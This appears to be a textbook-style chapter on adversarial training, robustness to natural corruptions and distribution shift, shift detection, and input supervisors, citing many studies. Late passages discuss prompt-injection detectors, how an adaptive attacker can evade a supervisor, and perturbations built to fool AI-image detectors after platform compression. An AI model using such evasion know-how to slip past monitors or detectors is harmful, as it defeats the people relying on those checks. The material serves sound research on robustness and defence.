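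Both methods made models much less accurate on fog and contrast, probably because these corruptions shrink the differences between an object and its background. If low contrast reduces a difference of 0.3 to 0.03, the remaining difference is about the size of the usual attack budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255. Adversarial training teaches a model not to rely on differences that small, because an attacker could erase them. Training with random noise also makes faint differences less reliable.

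Stronger noise made things worse. With a maximum of 0.4, Gaussian augmentation brought the overall average down to 74.7%, below ordinary training.

### The size of the budget

Later studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) traced much of the disagreement to the budget. Earlier researchers had mostly tested published models whose budgets were chosen to resist attacks, and those budgets are too large to give the best accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 was right about 74.5% of the time after ordinary training, 73.8% after adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, and 82.7% with a budget of 1/255. The larger budget lowered accuracy on clean images so much that accuracy on corrupted images fell too.

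The small budget also reduced the model's *calibration error*, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, from 16.6% to 10.8%. But the gains were much smaller on larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best version of adversarial training raised accuracy under corruption only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

Gaussian augmentation needs tuning too. Noise at a given level almost always has nearly the same length, so the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it, and training on them teaches a model little about the space inside. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on noisy images did best at almost exactly the noise level used in training, and worse at both lower and higher levels. Adding noise to only half of the images largely fixed this and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for their best adversarial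 training.

The contrast between the methods was sharper on full ImageNet. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C:

| Training | All corruptions | Without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 49.4% | 47.1% |
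| Worst noise distribution | 51.1% | 47.7% |

The adversarially trained network classified about 60% of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 75% for the ordinary network, so much of its poor score reflects a loss of general accuracy. Because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, the last column shows results without that overlap between training and testing. Noise training still gained almost 5 points there.

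In the last row's method, a small second network learns which *distribution* of pixel noise confuses the classifier most, and the classifier trains on random draws from it. Unlike an attacker, the second network can't tailor the noise to a particular image. Rusak and colleagues got slightly better results with this method than with Gaussian noise, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Among adversarially trained models, those that resist attacks better also tend to handle corruptions better. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024), a benchmark of 6,466 network designs, found this for every severe corruption except contrast. This helps a developer choose between designs, but it doesn't show that adversarial training beats ordinary training. How a model is adapted also matters. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tested a method that adapts only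 a small part of a large pretrained model. Models trained this way lost a smaller share of their clean accuracy under shift than models given full adversarial training on three of five tests.

### How robust training can choose the wrong feature

Adversarial training can also harm a model by changing which features it relies on. Suppose each input has two features and the label is $+1$ or $-1$. The *core* feature is 0.1 times the label, so its sign always matches the label. The *spurious* feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label in 95% of the training examples, but only because of how the developers collected them. An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2.

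| Feature the model uses | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without an attack, after the correlation disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Spurious | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The attacker can always flip the sign of the core feature by moving it from 0.1 to $-0.1$, but can only reduce the spurious feature from 1 to 0.8. Adversarial training therefore trains the model to rely on the spurious feature. When the correlation disappears, that feature matches the label only half the time, and accuracy drops to 50% even without an attacker.

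Using both features wouldn't help under attack. Among inputs whose spurious feature is $-1$, most have the label $-1$ and a core feature of $-0.1$, while a few have the label $+1$ and a core feature of 0.1. The attacker can move the core feature to 0 in both groups, which makes their inputs identical, so any model must get one group wrong. Predicting the majority label is the best option, and it limits accuracy under attack to 95%.

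The outcome again depends on the attack budget. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can't change the sign of the core feature, and a model that uses this feature is right 100% of the time even under attack.

Gaussian augmentation can cause the same mistake. With noise at $\sigma = 0.1$, a core value of 0.1 favors the label $+1$ by odds of only about 7 to 1, because noise often changes the sign. The spurious feature gives odds of 19 to 1, so the best classifier for the noisy data follows it on clean inputs where the two features disagree. The classifier follows the core feature on these inputs only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.08.

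### An attacker's effect on a linear model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out when this happens in linear models that predict a number. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are $\theta$, a change $\delta$ moves the prediction by $\theta\cdot\delta$, and the most an attacker can move it is

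$$\epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \theta_i^2}\;\text{ under } \ell_2, \qquad \epsilon\textstyle\sum_i |\theta_i|\;\text{ under } \ell_\infty.$$

Suppose a model has a weight of 1 on a core feature, and a spurious feature usually has the same value. Splitting the weight equally between the two features reduces the attacker's effect under $\ell_2$ from $\epsilon$ to $0.71\epsilon$, but under $\ell_\infty$ the effect remains $\epsilon$. If the spurious feature is instead ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it alone gives the same prediction and reduces the attacker's effect to $0.1\epsilon$. Consistent with this example, Moayeri and colleagues found that training against $\ell_2$ attacks increases reliance on spurious features in general, while training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks does so only when the spurious features are larger in scale than the core features.

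They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for each norm. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant share of clean accuracy, however the network was trained. ImageNet-C's corruptions degrade an object and its background alike, so they don't break the link between the two. On ObjectNet, which consists of household objects photographed in people's homes, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their clean accuracy than ordinary ones. But ObjectNet also changes object rotation and viewpoint, so the backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

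The ImageNet-9 test isolates the effect of the background by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. It compares accuracy when the new background comes from the same class with accuracy when it comes from a random class. Nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks lost more accuracy with random-class backgrounds than ordinary networks did. One ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its initial accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. Only five of the ten networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had a larger drop than ordinary networks, so the evidence for an effect from that training is weak.

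Spurious features can even make a model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green depending on their class. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint became a more reliable sign of the class, as long as the test pictures were tinted the same way. This counts against the common view that models are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious features.

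### When perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) showed in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that the trade-off has exceptions. They varied how strongly the spurious feature matched the label in training and how *separable* each feature was, meaning how far apart the two classes lay compared with the spread within them.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the model and the attack change together. Wang and colleagues simplified it to two stages. They trained a linear classifier on clean data, used it once to perturb the training data, and trained a second classifier on the result. They then tested both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature indicated the correct label only half the time.

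| Spurious correlation in training | More separable feature | Effect of $\ell_\infty$ perturbations under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Either | Often helpful |
| Severe | Core | Can be helpful |
| Severe | Spurious | Can be harmful |

Perturbations under $\ell_2$ could also do harm in the last case, and showed no consistent benefit in the others.

Comparing the features' average signals helps explain the pattern. Suppose a core feature averages 1 in the direction of the label, and a spurious feature has size 2 but matches the label only 70% of the time. The spurious feature's average is $0.7\times 2 - 0.3\times 2 = 0.8$. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation subtracts the same amount from both averages, which removes a larger share of the spurious signal and makes the core feature relatively more useful. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, its average is 1.8, and the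 core feature loses the larger share.

Developers can't yet use this result to predict what will happen to a real model, because the experiments used synthetic data with two features and separability is hard to measure in photographs. Wang and colleagues did repeat the experiments with standard adversarial training, which perturbs the data at every step, and saw the same pattern.

### Patterns that people can't see

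Some useful features are fragile without being spurious in the training data. A *nonrobust feature* is a pattern that helps to predict the label, but that a tiny perturbation can switch to indicate another class. People usually can't see such patterns. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for them in five sets of small medical images, borrowing an experiment that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had designed in 2019 for ordinary photographs:

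1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each image that it classifies correctly, choose another class at random.
3. Change the image by at most 4/255 per pixel value to make the network predict that class, and record the class as the new label.
4. Train a second network on the altered images, and test it on untouched ones with their true labels.

The images in the new training set would look unchanged but mislabelled to a radiologist. Only the nonrobust features match the new labels, so the second network should fail if those features carry no real information. The network was right 59% of the time on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 82% of the time on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

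Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to discourage networks from using these features. They tested all the networks on the original images and on corrupted versions with noise, blur, altered contrast and other changes. These are the results for the tissue images and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. The scores are *balanced accuracy*, which gives each class the same weight:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
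|---|---|---|
| Tissue, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retina, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retina, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered scores by 10 to 12 points on the original images and raised them by 21 to 33 points on the corrupted ones. If these figures carried over to a clinic, the adversarially trained network would be better overall only when more than about 37% of tissue images, or 24% of retinal scans, were corrupted, so the ordinary network would be better in a clinic with good equipment.

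On corrupted chest X-rays, however, adversarial training didn't give the best results, and the network trained only on nonrobust features did well. Mouton and colleagues call all the corrupted images out-of-distribution, but they didn't test natural shifts such as a move to another hospital. They also didn't train any network on corrupted images, which takes less computation than adversarial training and might have narrowed the gap.

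### Do tiny changes matter?

The 2019 work on photographs led to a public exchange about whether robustness to small-norm changes matters for security or everyday use. Critics saw nonrobust features as one case of the familiar problem of models relying on superficial patterns that fail when conditions change. In one experiment, models correctly classified about half of ImageNet from pictures filtered to leave only fine detail, which looked plain grey to people. The critics argued that adversarial training moves this weakness rather than removing it, making models less sensitive to fine patterns and more sensitive to broad, smooth changes such as fog. They concluded that small-norm robustness had little to do with security or real use, and called for tests with a much wider range of changes.

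Ilyas's team agreed that small-norm changes are a very small part of what models should withstand. They wanted to show that models rely on patterns people can't perceive, which small attacks can expose. Their case is stronger if models also use other patterns people can't understand. They added that researchers had usually treated sensitivity to noise as a bug that would disappear as models improved, whereas a model can be fragile because it has learned something that actually predicts the label.

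Later evidence on everyday use mostly supports the critics. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to small-norm attacks correlated with steadier answers across video frames, but only weakly with better results on newly collected photographs. The medical results are more favourable to adversarial training, but only for simulated corruptions. In security, small-norm robustness matters when an altered picture has to look unchanged to a person. It gives little protection against phishers who crop or cover a logo, because they have no reason to keep their changes small.

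### One formula for attacks and shifts

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) treats attacks and shifts as the same mathematical problem. Developers choose a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions that the model might meet, and minimise the loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

This is ordinary training if $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training distribution $P$, and adversarial training if $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution an attacker can produce by moving each input by at most $\epsilon$.

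A *Wasserstein ball* is a looser version of the second choice. It contains all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of $P$, which limits how far inputs move on average instead of how far each one moves. Suppose three images lie at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 3 from their nearest errors. An attacker who may move each image by up to 0.3 can fool the model only on the first. If the limit is an average of 0.3, the attacker may move the images by a total of 0.9, and fooling the model on the first two takes only 0.7.

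Solving this problem exactly is difficult for a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the limit with a price $\gamma$ for movement. For each training example, the inner search becomes

$$\max_{x'}\;\big[L(f_\theta(x'),y) - \gamma\,\|x'-x\|^2\big].$$

The search moves an input further only while the added loss exceeds the added penalty for moving it. If the loss is smooth and the penalty high enough, there is a single best $x'$, and gradient steps find it easily. The method then has a guarantee for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The guarantee covers only moderate shifts, because larger ones require a lower penalty, which makes the search hard again. It also assumes that labels stay the same when inputs move, so it doesn't cover concept shift.

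The other common choice of $\mathcal{U}$ contains every possible mix of known groups, such as younger and older patients. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training minimises that group's loss. The earlier patient model was right about 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones, while another model might be right about 90% and 88%. If 80% of patients are younger, the first model has the higher average accuracy, at 92% against 89.6%, but group DRO would choose the second. If the share of older patients rose to 60%, the second model would be more accurate, at 88.8% against 86%.

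In the two-feature example, the feature a DRO model relies on depends on the set. With a Wasserstein ball large enough to let the attacker reverse the core feature, the model relies mainly on the spurious feature. With two groups, one where the spurious feature matches the label and one where it doesn't, the model relies mainly on the core feature, because using the spurious one would make it wrong about the whole second group. The first model is safe from the attack but fails under the shift, and the second does the reverse. Group DRO also requires developers to know which groups matter and to have examples of each.

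### Searching through weather

A small budget around each image contains few of the changes that weather or lighting produce. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), an overview of adversarial robustness, notes that attacks can't measure worst-case robustness to natural changes when the distance they use doesn't match how those changes occur. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, therefore changed what the search is allowed to vary. They trained an image generator $G(x,z)$ that takes a picture $x$ and a setting $z$ and returns the same scene with, for example, more snow. The generator can learn this from unlabelled pictures taken in different conditions. Training then solves

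$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{z\in Z} L\big(f_\theta(G(x,z)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $Z$ is the permitted range of settings. The simplest version of the method picks one setting at random for each picture. A second version tries several random settings and trains on the worst, and a third searches for the worst with gradient steps, as PGD does with pixels.

Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points over other methods on parts of ImageNet-C. Like any gains from training on the test corruptions, these don't show how a model will handle unfamiliar corruptions.

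Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested the approach on small pictures of 14 kinds of traffic sign. These are the accuracies in the heaviest of five levels of rain:

| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes up to 8/255 | 54.0% |
| Heavy generated rain, random setting | 59.2% |
| Heavy generated rain, worst setting found | 62.8% |
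| Mild generated rain, random setting | 66.1% |
| Mild generated rain, worst setting found | 70.2% |

Pixel-based adversarial training was worse than ordinary training, while every version with generated rain was better. Surprisingly, training on mild rain worked better for a downpour than training on heavy rain. The generator may have produced less realistic pictures at the extreme setting, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was the reason. For snow, training on heavy snow worked slightly better in the worst conditions than training on mild snow.

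Realistic weather helped more than the search for the worst case. Training with random mild rain scored 8.2 points higher than ordinary training. Searching for the worst setting added another 4.1 points but required ten gradient steps for every batch. In the heaviest snow, the random and worst-case versions both scored about 76%, with no statistically significant difference.

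## Telling the causes apart in deployment

Training a model on generated rain helps only if rain is causing its errors. Once a model is in use, its operator has the inputs and outputs but often no labels, because the right answers arrive months later or never. The operator has to work out whether the inputs have changed, whether a particular input is unusual, and whether accuracy has fallen. These questions need separate methods, because a change in the inputs doesn't always reduce accuracy, which can also fall without any visible change in them.

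### Testing for a change in the stream

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same distribution. Pictures have too many pixel values for a direct comparison to work well, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing them to a few numbers first. The best method overall used the outputs of the classifier itself:

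1. Run the model on a sample of old inputs that it didn't train on and on a sample of recent ones. Keep the probability it gives each class, which makes ten numbers per picture for a digit reader.
2. For each class, apply the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. It finds the probability threshold at which the shares of old and new inputs below the threshold differ most.
3. Convert each of the ten gaps into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.
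4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below $0.05/10 = 0.005$. Dividing by ten keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even though the test makes ten comparisons.

A gap has to exceed about 8 percentage points to raise an alarm when each sample has 1,000 inputs, and about 24 points when each has 100.

The test assumes that the inputs in each sample are independent draws from one distribution. Traffic camera images violate this assumption because they differ between day and night, so a reference sample taken by day would cause an alarm every evening. The test also misses any shift that doesn't change the model's outputs.

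Rabanser and colleagues simulated many shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, affecting between a tenth and all of the new inputs. These are the shares of trials in which the test detected four of them:

| Shift | 100 new inputs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rotations, movements and zooms | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Fewer pictures of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
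| Faint Gaussian noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

An alarm from a shift test doesn't mean accuracy has fallen. The test detected a difference between MNIST's training and test digits, which researchers usually treat as samples from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

### Checking again and again

An operator who tests fresh data every day at the 5% level has a $1 - 0.95^{30} = 79\%$ chance of at least one false alarm in a month without any shift. Repeatedly checking one growing sample also makes a false alarm more likely, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows for an ordinary confidence bound. A *sequential* test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

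*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) builds such tests from a series of imaginary bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, adapted the idea to a fixed reference sample:

1. Reduce each of $n$ old inputs to a single score, such as the entropy of the model's class probabilities.
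2. When a new input arrives, find the share of reference scores that are no higher than its score.
3. Subtract the share expected if nothing has changed, and call the result $Z_t$.
4. Starting with an imaginary wealth of $M_0 = 1$, update it to $M_t = M_{t-1}(1 + \lambda_t Z_t)$. The stake $\lambda_t$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on earlier results.
5. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm limit of 5%.

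The expected share in step 3 starts at one half but changes as inputs arrive. A reference sample may contain few high scores by chance, and many new inputs will then rank near the top even without a shift. Kuang and Xia worked out the exact correction. If $N_j$ earlier inputs had rank $j$, the next input has that rank with probability $(1+N_j)/(n+t)$.

If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20 is at most 1 in 20. If instead every new input scores higher than all 1,000 reference inputs, $Z_t$ is close to 0.5. With a constant stake of 0.5, the wealth then grows by about 25% per input and passes 20 times its starting value after 14 inputs.

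With 50 clean CIFAR-10 pictures as the reference, the method detected severe corruption within 20 pictures in 80% of trials. A standard method, which keeps adding new inputs to its reference sample, needed 40 pictures to reach the same rate. With 20 reference pictures, the two methods needed 28 and 176 pictures respectively. The standard method does badly after an early shift because its reference sample soon fills up with shifted inputs.

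A higher-or-lower comparison can miss a shift that spreads scores in both directions. Kuang and Xia therefore also bet on whether scores are moving towards the extremes, and average the wealth from the two sets of bets. As before, they assume that inputs are independent draws from one distribution when nothing has changed.

A small reference sample also limits what any test of this kind can detect. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and a shift raises them by 0.2 standard deviations. With 50 reference inputs, the chance of ever detecting the shift is at most 41%, however long the stream. The operator eventually knows the new distribution precisely, but 50 inputs give only a rough estimate of the old one. With 1,000 reference inputs, this limit rises to practically 100%.

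### Scoring a single input

A test on a whole stream can't show whether one picture is unusual, so developers add a *supervisor*, a component that scores each input and flags any that score above a threshold.

The simplest supervisor calculates the entropy of the model's class probabilities. If the model assigns a digit a 99% probability of being a 7 and a 1% probability of being a 1, the entropy is 0.08 bits. A 60/40 split gives 0.97 bits. The operator sets the threshold using normal inputs, for example at the entropy that 95% of them fall below. This method works only if entropy is higher for the inputs the model gets wrong.

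A *surprise* score uses the network's inner values instead of its final answer. The Mahalanobis version works like this:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record the values in an inner layer.
2. For each class $c$, calculate the mean $\mu_c$ of these values and their covariance $\Sigma_c$, which describes how they vary together.
3. For a new picture that the network assigns to class $c$, record its inner values $a$ and calculate the distance
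$$d = \sqrt{(a-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(a-\mu_c)}.$$
4. Flag the picture if $d$ is above the threshold.

With only one inner value, $d$ would be the number of standard deviations from the class average. The score relies on unusual pictures producing unusual inner values, but networks sometimes give an unfamiliar picture almost the same inner values as a familiar one, a problem called *feature collapse*.

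### Sixteen supervisors and four kinds of trouble

Weiss and colleagues compared 16 supervisors on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. They used four network designs and trained each five times. For each dataset they built four sets of difficult inputs:

- *Ambiguous* pictures, which a generator had made by blending two classes.
- *Adversarial* pictures from four standard attacks on the classifier.
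- *Corrupted* pictures from existing benchmarks.
- *Invalid* pictures, meaning clothes for the digit networks and digits for the clothes networks.

They added other ambiguous pictures to the training data, so that the ambiguous test pictures would be hard without being unfamiliar. They then measured how well each supervisor separated difficult pictures from normal ones. These are AUROCs on MNIST, averaged over the network designs, for seven of the supervisors:

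| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Entropy with random parts of the network switched off (dropout) | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement among 20 networks | 0.84 | not tested | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Dissector, which checks whether inner layers support the answer | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the picture | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
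| Surprise, distance to nearest training pictures | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Softmax entropy was among the best supervisors for ambiguity and among the weaker ones for everything else, while the Mahalanobis score had the opposite pattern. When a figure is halfway between a 1 and a 7, the model divides its probability between two classes, so the entropy is high. The activations it produces are familiar, because the network trained on similar figures. A picture of a shoe produces unfamiliar activations, but the network must still divide its probability among ten digits and may give nearly all of it to one, which makes the entropy low.

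Familiarity explains why the surprise score can't detect ambiguity, but on its own it should give an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.31 means that ambiguous digits usually scored as less surprising than normal ones. One possible reason is that the generator's pictures vary less than real handwriting.

The reversal also appeared on Fashion-MNIST. Entropy scored 0.92 on ambiguous clothes and 0.61 to 0.74 on the other three sets. The Mahalanobis method scored 0.32 on ambiguous clothes and 0.83 to 0.95 on the others. The autoencoder was less consistent. It detected clothes among digits almost perfectly but scored only 0.49 on digits among clothes, probably because a network that has learned to rebuild detailed pictures can also rebuild simple ones.

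An operator who runs both kinds of supervisor can separate ambiguous inputs, which have high entropy and low surprise, from unfamiliar ones. The operator cannot tell corrupted, invalid and adversarial inputs apart this way, because all three raise the surprise score. The networks had also trained on many ambiguous images. In a system trained without them, an ambiguous input may also be unfamiliar, so the two signals will overlap more.

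In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of methods to outline lung nodules, throat tumours and parts of the eye on medical images that several experts had also outlined. For most combinations, the aleatoric score was the better predictor of disagreement between experts, and the epistemic score was the better detector of unfamiliar images. However, the two scores were often entangled. Except in ensembles, the method chosen for aleatoric uncertainty also affected how well the epistemic score detected unfamiliar images.

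An ensemble of five ordinary networks did very well on all tasks. This result is somewhat more favorable to ensembles than those of Weiss and colleagues, whose disagreement score didn't clearly separate ambiguous from unfamiliar pictures. The medical comparison didn't include distance-based scores such as the Mahalanobis score, so it doesn't show which approach is better.

### Why most alarms can be false

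Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is truly unusual, and that a detector flags 95% of unusual inputs and 5% of normal ones. Among 100,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unusual inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 normal inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are right. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, checking them all takes 85 hours. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

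AUROC doesn't depend on how common unusual inputs are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when unusual inputs are rare. If the scores of normal and unusual inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches 90% of unusual inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it catches only 43%, and if one input in 1,000 is unusual, about 30% of its alarms are correct.

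The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common unusual inputs are in the stream. During a power cut, half of the junctions a driverless car reaches might be unusual, and 95% of the first detector's alarms would then be correct. A test on the whole stream can therefore help an operator interpret alarms about single inputs.

Normal inputs can shift too, and this can raise the false-alarm rate. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to a language model in the text it processes. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct), but it flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim chose these prompts, which concerned security or related topics, to provoke false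 alarms, so this figure is not the detector's false-alarm rate in everyday use.

None of the three detectors trained for the study had a threshold that gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on those prompts. Training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts of the same style, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained.

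An F1 score also depends on the share of attacks in the test. A detector that catches 98% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless prompts has an F1 score of 0.98 when half the prompts are attacks. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only about 5% of the prompts it flags are attacks.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who wants to know whether accuracy has fallen can estimate it from the model's confidence. *Average thresholded confidence*, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced, works like this:

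1. Measure the model's accuracy on old labelled data that it didn't train on. Suppose it is 92%.
2. Give each of these inputs a confidence score, such as the highest class probability, and find the threshold that 92% of them exceed.
3. Score the new, unlabelled inputs. If 81% exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

The method doesn't require every input above the threshold to be right. It needs only the *share* above it to match the share of right answers, both before and after the shift. Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with true accuracy and with a simpler method that averages the model's confidence. These are the average errors in percentage points:

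| Test | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| The same classes, unfamiliar subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, unfamiliar subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The rows with unfamiliar subgroups cover pictures from known classes that show kinds of animal or object missing from the training data. The estimates were worst for these pictures, where an operator would most need them.

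Garg and colleagues also proved that no method works for every shift. The flu example from earlier shows why. When 5% of patients had flu, 14% had a fever, and a model that diagnosed flu in everyone with a fever was right 90% of the time. If 34% of patients now have a fever, the cause could be label shift or covariate shift, and the unlabeled data would be the same in both cases. Under label shift, 30% of patients have flu and the model is still right 90% of the time. Under covariate shift, a patient with a fever still has only a 32% chance of flu, and the model is right 77% of the time.

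The cause of a shift can also lie in the records instead of the population. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. If recorded listening drops, customers may be losing interest, or the software may have failed to match some accounts with their listening history and filled in zeros. Leest and colleagues simulated both and estimated the model's F1 score by three methods. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

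| What changed | Assume no change | Assume the customers changed | Assume the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The third column uses importance weighting, and the last uses *optimal transport*, which pairs new records with old ones and assumes that the outcomes stayed the same. Each method was accurate only when its assumption was right, and when both changes happened, the best estimate came from assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording faults inside the data pipeline, such as failed matches and outdated tables, and reproducing them on old labelled data. In tests with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates.

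*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a second, broadly trained model alongside the original, because a model's own outputs become less reliable as evidence under distribution shift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class, which helps when some classes are rare.

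Even a few true labels are more useful than these refinements when the cause is unknown. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many model-made labels with a few true ones. Suppose the model-made labels imply an error rate of 6% on 10,000 inputs. If true labels for a random 200 of these show an error rate 3 percentage points higher than the model-made labels imply for the same 200, the corrected estimate is 9%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that look most typical of the new data, since poor accuracy on those is a sign that the shift is harmful.

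### Why natural tests give no assurance against an attacker

Suppose a supervisor catches 95% of unusual inputs in a test on natural data. Nobody selects the inputs that weather and worn lenses produce to evade the supervisor, so the detection rate should hold as long as the same kinds of accident occur. But an attacker who learns which inputs the supervisor misses can keep using them, and the detection rate against that attacker could fall to zero even though the supervisor and its results on natural data haven't changed.

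An attacker must now both fool the classifier and stay below the supervisor's threshold. This can make an attack harder, but a test on natural inputs doesn't measure how much harder. Adding standard attacks to the test isn't enough, because they may target only the classifier, as did those behind the Mahalanobis score of 0.94 on adversarial digits. Weiss and colleagues caution that their supervisors aren't immune to attacks aimed at the supervisors themselves. They add that softmax entropy detects attacks that only just change the model's answer, but would fail against stronger ones that make the model confident in the wrong answer.

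Confident errors also inflate accuracy estimates that count every input above a confidence threshold as correct. Tests on the whole stream can miss a single altered input, since one among 10,000 hardly changes the distribution. Rabanser and colleagues state that they don't offer their test as a defence against worst-case attacks.

Shire and Kim's results have the same limit. Their attacker draws from a fixed collection of attacks and gets no feedback from the detector, so the results don't show how the detectors would perform against someone who adapts. Testers have to assume an attacker who knows about the monitor to measure that.

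### Platform processing and attacks together

Natural changes and attacks can affect the same input. Social media platforms shrink and compress pictures, which may destroy an adversarial perturbation or weaken the traces that a detector of AI-generated pictures relies on. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested attacks that account for this processing. They simulated resizing, compression and screenshots, and searched for changes that would still work on average after these steps. They confined the changes to a strip covering 22% of the picture's height, to resemble the edits in memes, and limited the change in each colour value to 16/255.

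Their fakes came from an image generator, Stable Diffusion, and their real pictures from a standard collection. These are the results for a detector built on CLIP, with the altered strip at the bottom:

| Pictures | AUROC | Fakes classified as real |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.996 | 5.5% |
| One change shared by many pictures | 0.923 | 34.5% |
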